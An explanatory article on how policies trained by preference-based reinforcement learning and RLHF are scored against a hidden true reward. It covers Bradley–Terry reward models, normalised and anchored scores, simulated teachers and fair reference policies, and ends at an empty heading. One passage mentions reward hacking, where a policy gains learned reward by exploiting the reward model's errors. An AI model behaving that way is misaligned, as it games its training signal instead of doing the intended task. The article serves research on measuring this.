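# How to evaluate reinforcement learning on learned reward models against the true reward

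## What is compared when a policy is trained on a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function assigns a number to what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total. The reward function is easy to write for an arcade game, because the game keeps score. Many other tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples, and warns that a simple hand-written reward function that only approximates the goal often produces behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the programmer wanted.

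Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the written reward function with a learned one. People watch pairs of short recordings and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give scores that agree with their picks, and the program then trains on those scores. Chatbot developers use the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys this form.

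A policy trained on a learned reward becomes good at earning a high score from the reward model, but that score doesn't establish how good it is at the task. To measure task performance, researchers mostly use tasks that have a written reward function. They train one policy on preferences, with the function hidden, and compare it with another trained on the function itself.

### A robot that has to walk

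A common test task is Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane. It belongs to the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. At each time step, the *policy*, a rule that is in practice a neural network, receives 24 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and returns six numbers that drive them (*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, 2026). An *episode* is one attempt at the task. In this suite, it lasts 1000 steps even if the robot falls over at step 20, a convention that *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) also describes.

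The *reward* for a step lies between 0 and 1. *Intrinsically Motivated Self-supervised Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prints the code, which comes down to

reward = standing × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

Here "standing" combines the height of the torso (weight three quarters) with how upright it is (one quarter). "Speed" is 1 at the target speed, 0.5 at half of it and 0 at a standstill. An upright robot earns 1 per step at the target speed and one sixth per step if it never moves.

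The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A robot that walks perfectly collects 1000, one that stands still about 167, and one that lies still on the floor close to nothing. Start positions vary, so researchers average the return over several episodes. Training algorithms often use a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ just below 1. Christiano and colleagues used 0.995 for their robots, which reduces a reward 200 steps away to 37 per cent of its value. Published returns are usually undiscounted sums.

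### From comparisons to a reward model

If nobody had written that code, the reward could be learned from human comparisons instead. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The current policy moves the robot and collects reward from the current reward model. A selection step cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and shows them in pairs to a rater, who takes three to five seconds to answer. A fitting step adjusts the reward model to all the answers so far. For a two-legged robot much like Walker, raters were instructed to look first at whether the robot's centre moves to the right, and to break near-ties by how high the centre is.

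The fitting step needs a rule that links scores to picks. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Write R̂(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of clip A. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))]

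The fit minimises the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)]

If the rater picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the rater picked B, μ_A is 0 and μ_B is 1. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the reward model's predicted rewards sum to 4.0 for clip A, in which Walker strides, and 2.5 for clip B, in which it stumbles. The gap is 1.5, so P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82. If the rater picks A, the comparison adds 0.20 to the loss, the negative logarithm of 0.82. If the rater picks B, it adds 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P(A ≻ B) − μ_A, so picking A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.18, while picking B, the answer the model considered less likely, pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.82.

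Christiano and colleagues corrected for carelessness by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This changes a prediction of 0.82 to 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95. People make mistakes at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious, and the plain formula doesn't account for this. For a language model, the "clip" is a complete answer to a prompt, and Liu and colleagues give the formula and the loss in the same form.

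### Two policies, three measures

The comparison is between two policies trained with the same algorithm and the same budget. One trains on the *learned reward*, the output of the reward model. The other, the *reference policy*, trains on the *true reward*, the function that defines the task and that the preference learner has no access to. Christiano and colleagues wanted the preference-trained policy to do nearly as well as the reference policy, not to beat it.

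Three measures can describe either policy. *Learned return* is the sum of learned reward over an episode. Anyone with the reward model can compute it during or after training with very little computation. The training algorithm optimizes learned return, so every run produces a curve of it, even on tasks where no other measure is available.

*True return* is the same sum computed with the true reward. Only an experimenter whose task has a written reward function can compute it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which experimenters use the true reward to generate preferences when no people are involved, hide it while the reward model learns, and then use it to score the finished policy. They can still monitor true return during training and use it to choose settings. Someone whose task has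 no written reward function, such as scrambling an egg, can't do this, so a method that needed careful tuning on a benchmark may do worse in use than its published score.

*Task success* is a yes-or-no judgment of an episode, which researchers report as a rate. It needs a test of success but no reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, scores walking robots by true return and robot arms by success, using tests supplied by the makers of the arm tasks. On physical hardware, success may be the only measure available. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to pull a drawer open beyond a fixed distance and counted successes over ten attempts. Success is normally judged at the end of an attempt, and each judgment on a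 real robot requires a separate attempt. Walker has no built-in test of success. A true return of 600 could come from a robot that walks slowly but steadily to the end, or from one that walks perfectly for 600 steps and then collapses.

### Why learned return has no unit

A true return of 900 on Walker is easy to interpret because the maximum is 1000 and a walker that stands still scores 167. The same number from a learned reward means nothing by itself, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two sums of rewards.

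If the learned rewards of two 50-step clips sum to 4.0 and 2.5, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the sums to 54.0 and 52.5. The gap is still 1.5, so every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the loss. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine this constant, however many are collected. But the constant adds 1000 to the learned return of a 1000-step Walker episode.

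With fixed-length episodes, the shift does not affect which policy is best, because every behaviour gains the same 1000. When episodes vary in length, it can. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one repair, which is to let a finished episode continue through endless steps of zero reward, so that the constant can be measured against zero.

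The more common remedy is to make every episode equally long, which also prevents episode endings from giving the agent information about the task that the learned reward doesn't supply. If Walker's episodes ended at the first fall, any constant positive reward would teach the robot to stay on its feet, whatever the raters had said. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and copying demonstrations, some popular test tasks with early endings require only one bit of information, the sign of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed early endings from their tasks and replaced them with penalties, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons.

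The scale of the learned reward is also not fixed, because it depends on how noisy the rater is. Lee and colleagues write the formula with a rationality constant β that multiplies both sums. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater approaches always picking the clip with more reward. Doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Most reward models set β to 1, so the rater's consistency affects the size of the learned rewards instead. If raters pick A over B 82 per cent of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two clips is 1.5. If more careful raters pick A 95 per cent of the time, the difference is 2.9, even though the clips and the true reward are the same.

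If the rater never errs, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' learned rewards widens. No finite gap fits best, so the size of the learned reward depends on when training stops and on how strongly the algorithm penalises large values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise carry information about how much better one clip is, while noiseless comparisons give only the order. Christiano and colleagues called the scale arbitrary and set it by hand, to a standard deviation of 1 for their robots and 0.05 for their Atari games.

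Potential-based shaping changes the reward more subtly, by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the robot's state. If Φ is ten times the height of the robot's torso, for example, the robot gets a bonus for raising its torso and loses it when the torso drops. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this never changes which policy is best. Without discounting, the bonuses over an episode sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. Two reward models can therefore be equally good for finding the best policy and still give different returns.

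Whether comparisons can detect shaping depends on what the rater compares. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole episodes cannot detect it if Φ is the same at every starting state. Comparisons of short clips that start and end in different states can in principle determine the shaping, provided that raters judge by the sum of rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that they do. Their example compares a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has not yet lost any reward, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by how much return its actions lose compared with the best available actions. In a delivery game on a grid, this account predicted the choices of crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk better than summed reward did.

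In a deterministic environment, the negative of that loss for one step equals the true reward plus the best return obtainable after the step, minus the best return obtainable before it. This is the true reward with shaping, where Φ is the best obtainable return. A reward model that fits such raters perfectly, up to a constant, therefore gives a flawless walker a learned return of zero and any other walker a negative return.

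Learned returns from two reward models are not comparable. Suppose one model reproduces Walker's true reward r exactly and another outputs 2r + 1 at each step of a 1000-step episode. Both have the same best policy. A policy with a true return of 900 scores 900 on the exact model, while a much worse policy with a true return of 600 scores 2 × 600 + 1000 = 2200 on the other. Learned returns from different points in the same run aren't comparable either, because the reward model keeps changing as answers come in. Scoring several policies on one frozen reward model gives a valid ranking by that model's reward, but a policy may rank highly because of reward hacking, behaviour that gains learned reward by exploiting the model's errors. The unit of true return is also arbitrary, but the same fixed function scores both policies being compared, so dividing one policy's return by the other's gives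 a normalised return.

### Tests on tasks that already have a reward

The tasks that motivated learned reward models have no true reward. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, so they presented videos, and they noted that their method would be useful in just this situation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) write in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that comparison with a true reward is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". Researchers therefore test these methods mostly on tasks that already have a reward function and don't need a learned one.

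On such tasks a program can also replace the rater. This *simulated teacher* adds up the true reward in each clip and prefers the clip with the larger sum. People are less consistent, so Lee and colleagues built teachers with one flaw each. One chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. Another reverses one answer in ten. A short-sighted teacher discounts earlier rewards, so a reward 20 steps before the end of a clip counts for 12 per cent as much as one at the end. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

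The main advantage of a simulated teacher is speed. A program answers at once, so Lee and colleagues could repeat every experiment ten times, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time for each run with real raters. A simulated teacher's answers also come from the true reward, so true return is the right measure of whether the learner picked up what it should have. The practice was still in use in 2026, when Luu and colleagues called it common and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapted the flawed simulated teachers of Lee and colleagues to ratings of single clips.

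Experiments with simulated teachers leave mostly the human part untested. A simulated teacher that sums reward over a clip satisfies the learner's main assumption by construction; with β = 1 and no other flaw, it is the Bradley–Terry model that the learner fits. If people judge more as Knox and colleagues suggest, a good score with such a teacher is weak evidence of how well the method works with people. Real errors may also depend on what a clip shows. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates such errors but leaves how often non-experts make them to future work. Finally, a task whose goal fits into a dozen lines of code may be easier to learn from comparisons than one whose goal nobody can write down, and this can't be checked with a simulated teacher.

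When researchers have trained policies with both human and simulated answers, the results have usually been similar, with exceptions in both directions. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except that a four-legged robot learned markedly better from human answers, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer it upright. Luu and colleagues found almost no difference on a door-opening task (84.0 per cent success with simulated answers, 85.6 with human ones), but on one set of recordings of a two-legged walker, the normalised score was 108.1 with simulated answers and 90.8 with human ones. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, every method they compared failed with simulated answers, even with large numbers of them, so they used human answers instead.

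## How is such a policy scored against one trained on the true reward?

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on eight robotics tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and seven Atari games. On each task, they trained some policies on human answers, some on a simulated teacher's answers, and some on the true reward as a reference. They plotted true return for all the policies, even those that had no access to the true reward, so the learning curves are directly comparable.

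### Results on robots and Atari games

The reward models for the robots learned from 700 human answers or from 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. With 700 answers, the preference-trained policies nearly matched the reference policies on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better than the reference policies. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it was positive for any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the policy got credit earlier.

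Ant, a four-legged robot, learned better from human answers. Its hand-written reward included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than the raters' preference for upright clips.

The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the policies matched or came close to the reference on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually came close. On Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched the reference. Human raters gave 5,500 answers per game, and training on these often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. On Q\*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

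The policy trained on human answers beat the reference policy most clearly on Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking cars. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the reference policy seldom received any reward to learn from, but raters tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. However, each result from human answers comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games.

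The training algorithm also had a large effect. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for the games, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) repeated the experiment with DQN, which instead learns to predict the return of each action, and set the true scores side by side:

| Game | A2C, 3,300 answers | A2C, 5,500 answers | DQN, 3,400 answers | DQN, 6,800 answers |
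|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

With about the same number of answers, changing the algorithm raised the Enduro score from 0 to 1,400 and cut the BeamRider score by more than half. If a preference-trained policy and its reference use different algorithms, a gap of this size between them is weak evidence about the reward model.

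### Removing hints about the task

A preference learner should learn about the task only from the answers. Besides removing early endings from the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and game endings from the Atari agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode. They also blacked out the score display, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, since a reward model could have obtained the reward directly from the screen.

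*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that shows the problem with letting episodes end early. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A faulty learner that assigns a negative reward to every state produces a policy that ends the episode at once, which is the best behaviour in the −1 version and the worst in the +1 version. Someone who ran only the −1 version would conclude that the learner works.

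Episode endings also affect what data the learner collects. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, describes early termination as a form of reward shaping, because a character that falls receives no reward for the rest of the episode. Without early termination, the early training data consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), two algorithms learned to move three simulated robots when episodes ended at a fall, and neither learned when episodes continued. Removing the endings can therefore make a task much harder even for a policy trained on the true reward. The reference policy needs to train in the same modified environment, or the extra difficulty will be mistaken for a failure of the preference learner.

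The true reward may also need to change. Many walking tasks give a bonus for every step before a fall. With a bonus of 1 per step, a robot that falls at step 20 gets a total bonus of 20 if the episode ends there, but 1000 if the episode always runs for 1000 steps. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* left this bonus out during training because it prevented a fair comparison of returns with and without early endings.

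Christiano and colleagues also removed the true reward's penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Raters can't see torque in a video, so with the penalty in place, a policy could have moved exactly as they wanted and still lost true return. The penalty would also have biased the comparison between human and simulated answers, because the simulated answers come from the true reward and would have taken torque into account. However, with all these changes, the returns can no longer be compared with published returns on the standard tasks.

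### Dividing by the reference

Raw returns can't be averaged across tasks, because 900 is excellent on Walker and poor on BeamRider. Lee and colleagues therefore divide by the return of the reference policy:

normalised return = true return of the preference-trained policy / true return of the reference policy

If the two policies collect 450 and 900 on Walker, the normalised return is 0.5. Doubling the true reward doubles both returns, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward changes the ratio, even though both policies behave exactly as before. For example, adding 1 to the reward at each of the 1000 steps would raise the ratio to 1450 / 1900 = 0.76.

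The ratio is misleading when returns are negative, as they can be on tasks that penalize time or energy use. Suppose the preference-trained policy scores −200 and the reference −100. The ratio is 2, which looks like a large win even though the preference-trained policy did worse. If that policy improved to +50, well above the reference, its ratio would fall to −0.5. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem on their benchmark because the walking tasks never give negative rewards and the robot-arm tasks are scored by success rate.

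The repair is to measure both policies from the return of a random policy:

anchored score = (true return − random return) / (reference return − random return)

If a random policy scores −500, the score in the example becomes (−200 + 500) / (−100 + 500) = 300 / 400 = 0.75, so the preference-trained policy achieved three quarters of the reference's improvement over random behaviour. A constant added to the reward at every step of a fixed-length episode now cancels, as does any change of scale.

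Knox and colleagues used a score of this kind for their delivery game, with the best possible policy as the reference. Their printed formula subtracts the random return only in the numerator, which would give 300 / −100 = −3 in the example. They intend an optimal policy to score 1, but with this formula it does so only if the random policy's return is zero, so the denominator needs the same subtraction. They count scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. In a small grid world they could calculate the best policy almost exactly. On a task like Walker, a trained reference policy has to replace it, and a score of 1 then means only that the policy is as good as the reference.

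Anchoring matters most on tasks where a random policy already collects a high reward. If a random policy collects 600, the preference-trained policy 700 and the reference 800, the plain ratio is 0.88 and the anchored score is 0.5. The anchored score becomes unstable when the reference barely outperforms the random policy. If the random policy collects 100, the reference 110 and the preference-trained policy 130, the anchored score is 3.

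D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour for *offline* learning (training on recordings, without new attempts at the task), uses the anchored form multiplied by 100. Its reference is a fixed expert score supplied with each task. A D4RL score of 108 means the policy improved on random by 8 per cent more than the expert did. It is not evidence that training on preferences beat training on the true reward, which would require a comparison with a policy trained on the true reward from the same recordings.

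### Averaging over the whole of training

The formulas above can use returns at the end of training. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, compute the ratio throughout training and average it:

time-averaged score = (1/T) Σ_t (return of the preference-trained policy at time t / return of the reference policy at time t)

Suppose the reference policy scores 200, 600, 900, 950 and 950 at five checkpoints, and the preference-trained policy scores 50, 240, 630, 855 and 950. The ratios of the preference-trained policy's score to the reference policy's score are 0.25, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.65, although the two policies have the same final score.

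A time-averaged score can understate how well the final policy performs. On a door-opening task, Verma and Metcalf's method reached 100 per cent success after about 350,000 training steps, but its time-averaged score, computed there from success rates, is 0.65. A reader who mistook 0.65 for the final success rate would conclude that the policy fails about a third of the time. Time-averaged and final scores can also rank methods differently. On Walker, the competing method SURF has a higher time-averaged score (0.66 against 0.60), although Verma and Metcalf judge from the learning curves that their method matches or exceeds its competitors on every task.

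The average also depends heavily on early training, when the reference return is small and a small difference changes the ratio a lot. For success rates, the ratio is undefined until the reference has its first success, and the printed formula doesn't cover this case. Dividing the total of the policy's curve by the total of the reference curve avoids both problems. In the five-checkpoint example, that gives 2725 / 3600 = 0.76.

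### What a score above 1 can mean

No policy can have a higher expected true return than the best policy for the true reward. If the final score is above 1, either the reference policy was not optimal or one of the averages was off by chance.

When the reference policy falls short of what is achievable, a policy trained on a learned reward can outscore it because the learned reward is better shaped. The best evidence comes from Enduro, where one policy was trained on human answers and another on simulated answers, with the same algorithm and type of reward model. The policy trained on simulated answers scored 0 and the one trained on human answers beat the reference, so the difference probably lies in what the raters rewarded. But Christiano and colleagues note that the human-trained policy did about as well as DQN does on the game. The true reward was therefore learnable, and the raters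 helped A2C past a difficulty that DQN could overcome without them.

In other cases the reference algorithm is weak. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained a simulated robotic hand to handle a pen, using recordings and human preferences. On one set of recordings their method scored 76.3, while two standard offline algorithms trained on the true reward, IQL and CQL, scored 53.8 and 44.2. This gap doesn't show that preferences are better than the true reward, because the method also uses a different algorithm, which has no reward model and trains the policy directly on predicted preferences. In a like-for-like comparison from the same experiment, IQL scored 53.0 with a learned reward, almost the same as its 53.8 with the true reward, so the gain came from the new algorithm. An and colleagues suspect that the older algorithms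 perform badly with the hand's 24 controls.

Their kitchen task, in which a robot arm must complete several chores in a row, shows how noise can produce a ratio above 1. CQL scored 12.3 with a learned reward and 10.7 with the true reward, a ratio of 1.15. The standard deviations over five runs were 7.7 and 10.8, so the difference is well within the noise. CQL's true-reward score was also a poor reference, since IQL scored 50.6 with the true reward on the same recordings.

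Telling these explanations apart takes extra runs. Training both policies again with new random seeds shows whether the advantage is larger than chance. If it is, the reference can then be trained for longer or with a second algorithm. If the reference catches up with longer training, it had the right reward but needed more time. Where the true reward has a known maximum, such as 1000 on Walker, the gap between the reference's score and that maximum shows, without extra runs, how much room there was to overtake it.

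One can test for shaping by keeping the algorithm fixed and improving the reward. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which learns from people's real-time feedback in three games, includes two such baselines. One trains on the game's own sparse reward, and the other on a dense reward that experts designed from distances and the area explored. A learner that beats only the sparse baseline may have gained from more frequent reward. Beating the dense baseline would be much stronger evidence that people's feedback contains something the experts left out.

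### What makes the reference policy fair

The score is meant to measure what is lost by learning the reward, so the two policies should differ only in the reward they were trained on. Most importantly, they should use the same algorithm. Suppose algorithm A earns a true return of 950 when trained on the true reward and 800 when trained on a learned one, while a weaker algorithm B earns 600 and 570. Dividing each algorithm's second return by its first gives 0.84 for A and 0.95 for B, so B loses less by learning the reward. Dividing B's 570 by A's 950 instead gives 0.60, which is below A's 0.84, so A is still the better choice for the task. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a table of normalised returns is ambiguous unless it includes the reference used.

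Many preference learners begin with *unsupervised pretraining*, in which the policy tries to reach as many different states as possible before it has any reward. This is meant to produce varied clips, because a rater learns little from two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. Since the exploration can also help the policy itself, Lee and colleagues gave the reference policies the same pretraining. Otherwise, part of the score could come from exploration rather than the learned reward. Training a policy with zero reward is another way to check for this.

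Tuning is harder to equalise. Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each environment. Christiano and colleagues mostly kept settings that were known to work with ordinary rewards, but they added a bonus for varied actions when a robot trained on a reward model, because a changing reward calls for more exploration. This adjustment is sensible, but it means that a small advantage, such as the one with 1,400 answers, may not come from the learned reward alone. Verma and Metcalf list a learning rate for the reference policy that is twice the preference learners' rate on Cheetah, a running robot. The best learning rate may differ between the two rewards, so identical settings aren't necessarily fair. Equal effort in choosing settings is a better standard, and a paper can report how many it tried for each reward.

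Both policies should also get the same number of environment steps, including those used for pretraining and for collecting clips. In offline learning, both should train on the same recordings, whose quality then limits both policies. *PAWS* (2026) takes its recordings from four stages of a single training run and shows their quality by listing the average return at each stage, and also the success rate for the robot arms.

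### Simulated teachers with flaws

A score obtained with a perfect teacher can be far too optimistic, so Lee and colleagues score each method with a perfect teacher and with each of five flawed ones. The flaws are easiest to compare using numbers from Walker, where a clip lasts 50 steps and can earn a reward of at most 50.

The noisy teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it picks the worse of two clips about 5 per cent of the time when they differ by 3 points, and about once in 22,000 answers when they differ by 10. Most of its errors are on close pairs, which are common early in training. Between a clip worth 1.0 and one worth 0.5, it picks the better clip only 62 per cent of the time. The mistaken teacher gets one answer in ten wrong, as often on obvious choices as on close ones. This rate is realistic, since *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* measured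 errors in 5 to 10 per cent of human answers. Errors at that rate did little harm in most games but were very damaging in Montezuma's Revenge.

The skipping and indifferent teachers use a threshold that rises as the policy improves:

threshold = (clip length / episode length) × average return of the current policy × 0.1

When the policy collects 600 per episode, an average clip is worth 30 and the threshold is 3. The skipping teacher skips a pair if both clips are worth less than 3. The indifferent teacher declares a tie if the clips' values differ by less than 3.

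Lee and colleagues tested two methods. PrefPPO is a version of the 2017 method with a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE adds pretraining and reuses old experience, recalculating its rewards whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, especially on the robot arms. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. Training the reward model with softer targets (0.95 instead of 1) barely helped PEBBLE on Walker with the mistaken teacher.

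On Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the perfect one. This is probably because the perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and the reward model gives that answer the same weight as any other. A method's performance with the perfect teacher is therefore not an upper limit on how well it can do.

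*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends this kind of test to groups of teachers, including adversarial ones (β = −1), who tend to prefer the worse clip. Its method, TTP, learns how much to trust each teacher. On Walker with few answers, replacing a random teacher with an adversarial one improved the result in three of four matched comparisons. This makes sense because a method can reverse the answers of a teacher who is usually wrong, while random answers contain no information.

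Adding simulated flaws to a simulated teacher still doesn't make its answers match human ones. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found that policies did better with human answers at the start of training and with simulated answers at the end, so which teacher looks better depends on when one measures. They also found that the two kinds of answers can lead to similar policies even when they don't agree closely, and concluded that simulated teachers are justified for developing methods. An and colleagues are more cautious and advise against treating the two as interchangeable. One of their baselines did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones.

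### Scores at different query budgets

The number of answers matters because they cost money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. A normalised return of 0.9 is a better result with 200 answers than with 20,000, so Lee and colleagues compare scores at several budgets, up to 2,000 queries for walking robots and 20,000 for robot arms.

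Each feedback budget needs its own training run. In a normal run, answers arrive on a schedule, so feedback and training both increase along the horizontal axis of a learning curve. On Walker, the preference learners of Verma and Metcalf had received 10 answers by step 30,000 and 20 by step 50,000. The return at step 50,000 doesn't show how well a policy can do with 20 answers, because the policy might improve a good deal if it kept training on the reward model learned from them.

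Plotting scores against the number of preferences can also show that something other than the amount of feedback is limiting a method, such as the recordings or the training algorithm. *PAWS* tested the method of An and colleagues on robot-arm tasks with 50 and with 500 preferences. The success rate was 15 per cent with either number, both for pressing a button and for opening a door. A plot can also show failures that testing a single number would miss. When An and colleagues varied the number of preferences for a hopping robot, a competing method learned to stand still at one of the numbers, 200.

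The quality of the answers also affects the curve. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* plots final performance on Walker against both the budget and the mix of teachers. It finds that the share of reliable teachers determines how much feedback is needed, and that collecting more answers did not make up for worse ones.

What counts as one query also matters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares a method that learns from ratings of single clips with methods that learn from comparisons, and gives each the same number of answers. A comparison involves two clips, so the person has to watch twice as many. *MAVRL* (2026) combines several kinds of feedback and lists a separate budget for each. On a simulated lunar lander, it uses 256 comparisons, 256 ratings, 256 signals to stop and 32 demonstrations. There is no natural way to convert between these, and demonstrating a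 landing surely takes longer than a click. Reporting the hours that people spent would make such methods easier to compare, but this isn't possible in experiments with simulated teachers.

### Scores in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still score policies with the hidden true reward, but many report true return or task success directly instead of a ratio. *PB²* (2025), which tests ways of choosing queries, reports the mean and standard deviation of true performance over ten runs on walking tasks. Its smallest tasks allow 4 to 20 queries. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* plots five individual runs and their mean on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. *PAWS* reports success rates with a margin of two standard errors.

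Raw scores avoid the problems of negative returns and weak references, and readers can normalise them later if the paper also reports a reference policy. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* plots a reference policy trained on the true reward with SAC. On the running robot, when one of the four teachers is adversarial, TTP scores about 800 and roughly matches the reference from the middle of training, while the best competing method scores at most 570. Dividing by the reference's score gives a normalised return of about 1 for TTP and at most about 0.7 for the competing method.

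*Residual Reward Models* (2025), which combines a learned reward with prior knowledge about the task, reports true return for walking robots and success rates for robot arms. It uses the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, as Lee and colleagues did. For the arms, it compares scores at the first training step where eight of ten runs of any one preference-based method reach 100 per cent success. This favours methods that learn quickly, because the fastest is nearly perfect at that step by construction, while one that needs a little longer can score badly even if it ends up just as good. Final success rates would show which of the slower methods catch up.

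## What does the learned return show that the true return cannot?

The true return measures how good a policy is. When it is low, you can't tell from it whether the cause is the reward model, the training algorithm or the raters, and each needs a different fix. The learned return has no unit, but it helps narrow down the cause.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had to find such causes on nine Atari games. Each policy began by imitating an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model fitted to 6,800 comparisons from a simulated teacher. The reward model also learned from extra pairs in which the expert's clip automatically counted as the better one. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the same algorithm trained on the game score:

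| Game | Trained on learned reward | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The true-reward policies had an advantage, because they received a reward at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the other policies' experience. But that alone doesn't explain why the preference-trained policies won on Pong and Private Eye and reached only 4 per cent of the other score on Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues name four possible causes of a low score:

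1. The reward model does not fit the answers.
2. The agent does not maximise the learned reward.
3. Some of the answers are mistakes.
4. The raters want something other than the true reward.

With an error-free simulated teacher, only the first two remain.

A score of 500 in Seaquest, a submarine game, doesn't show that two things went wrong. The policies never learned to surface, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to the removal of episode endings. The penalty for losing the game was small, and a submarine that stayed down had more time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also failed to convey how much more it is worth to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot, since a teacher gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100.

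### Scoring both policies with both rewards

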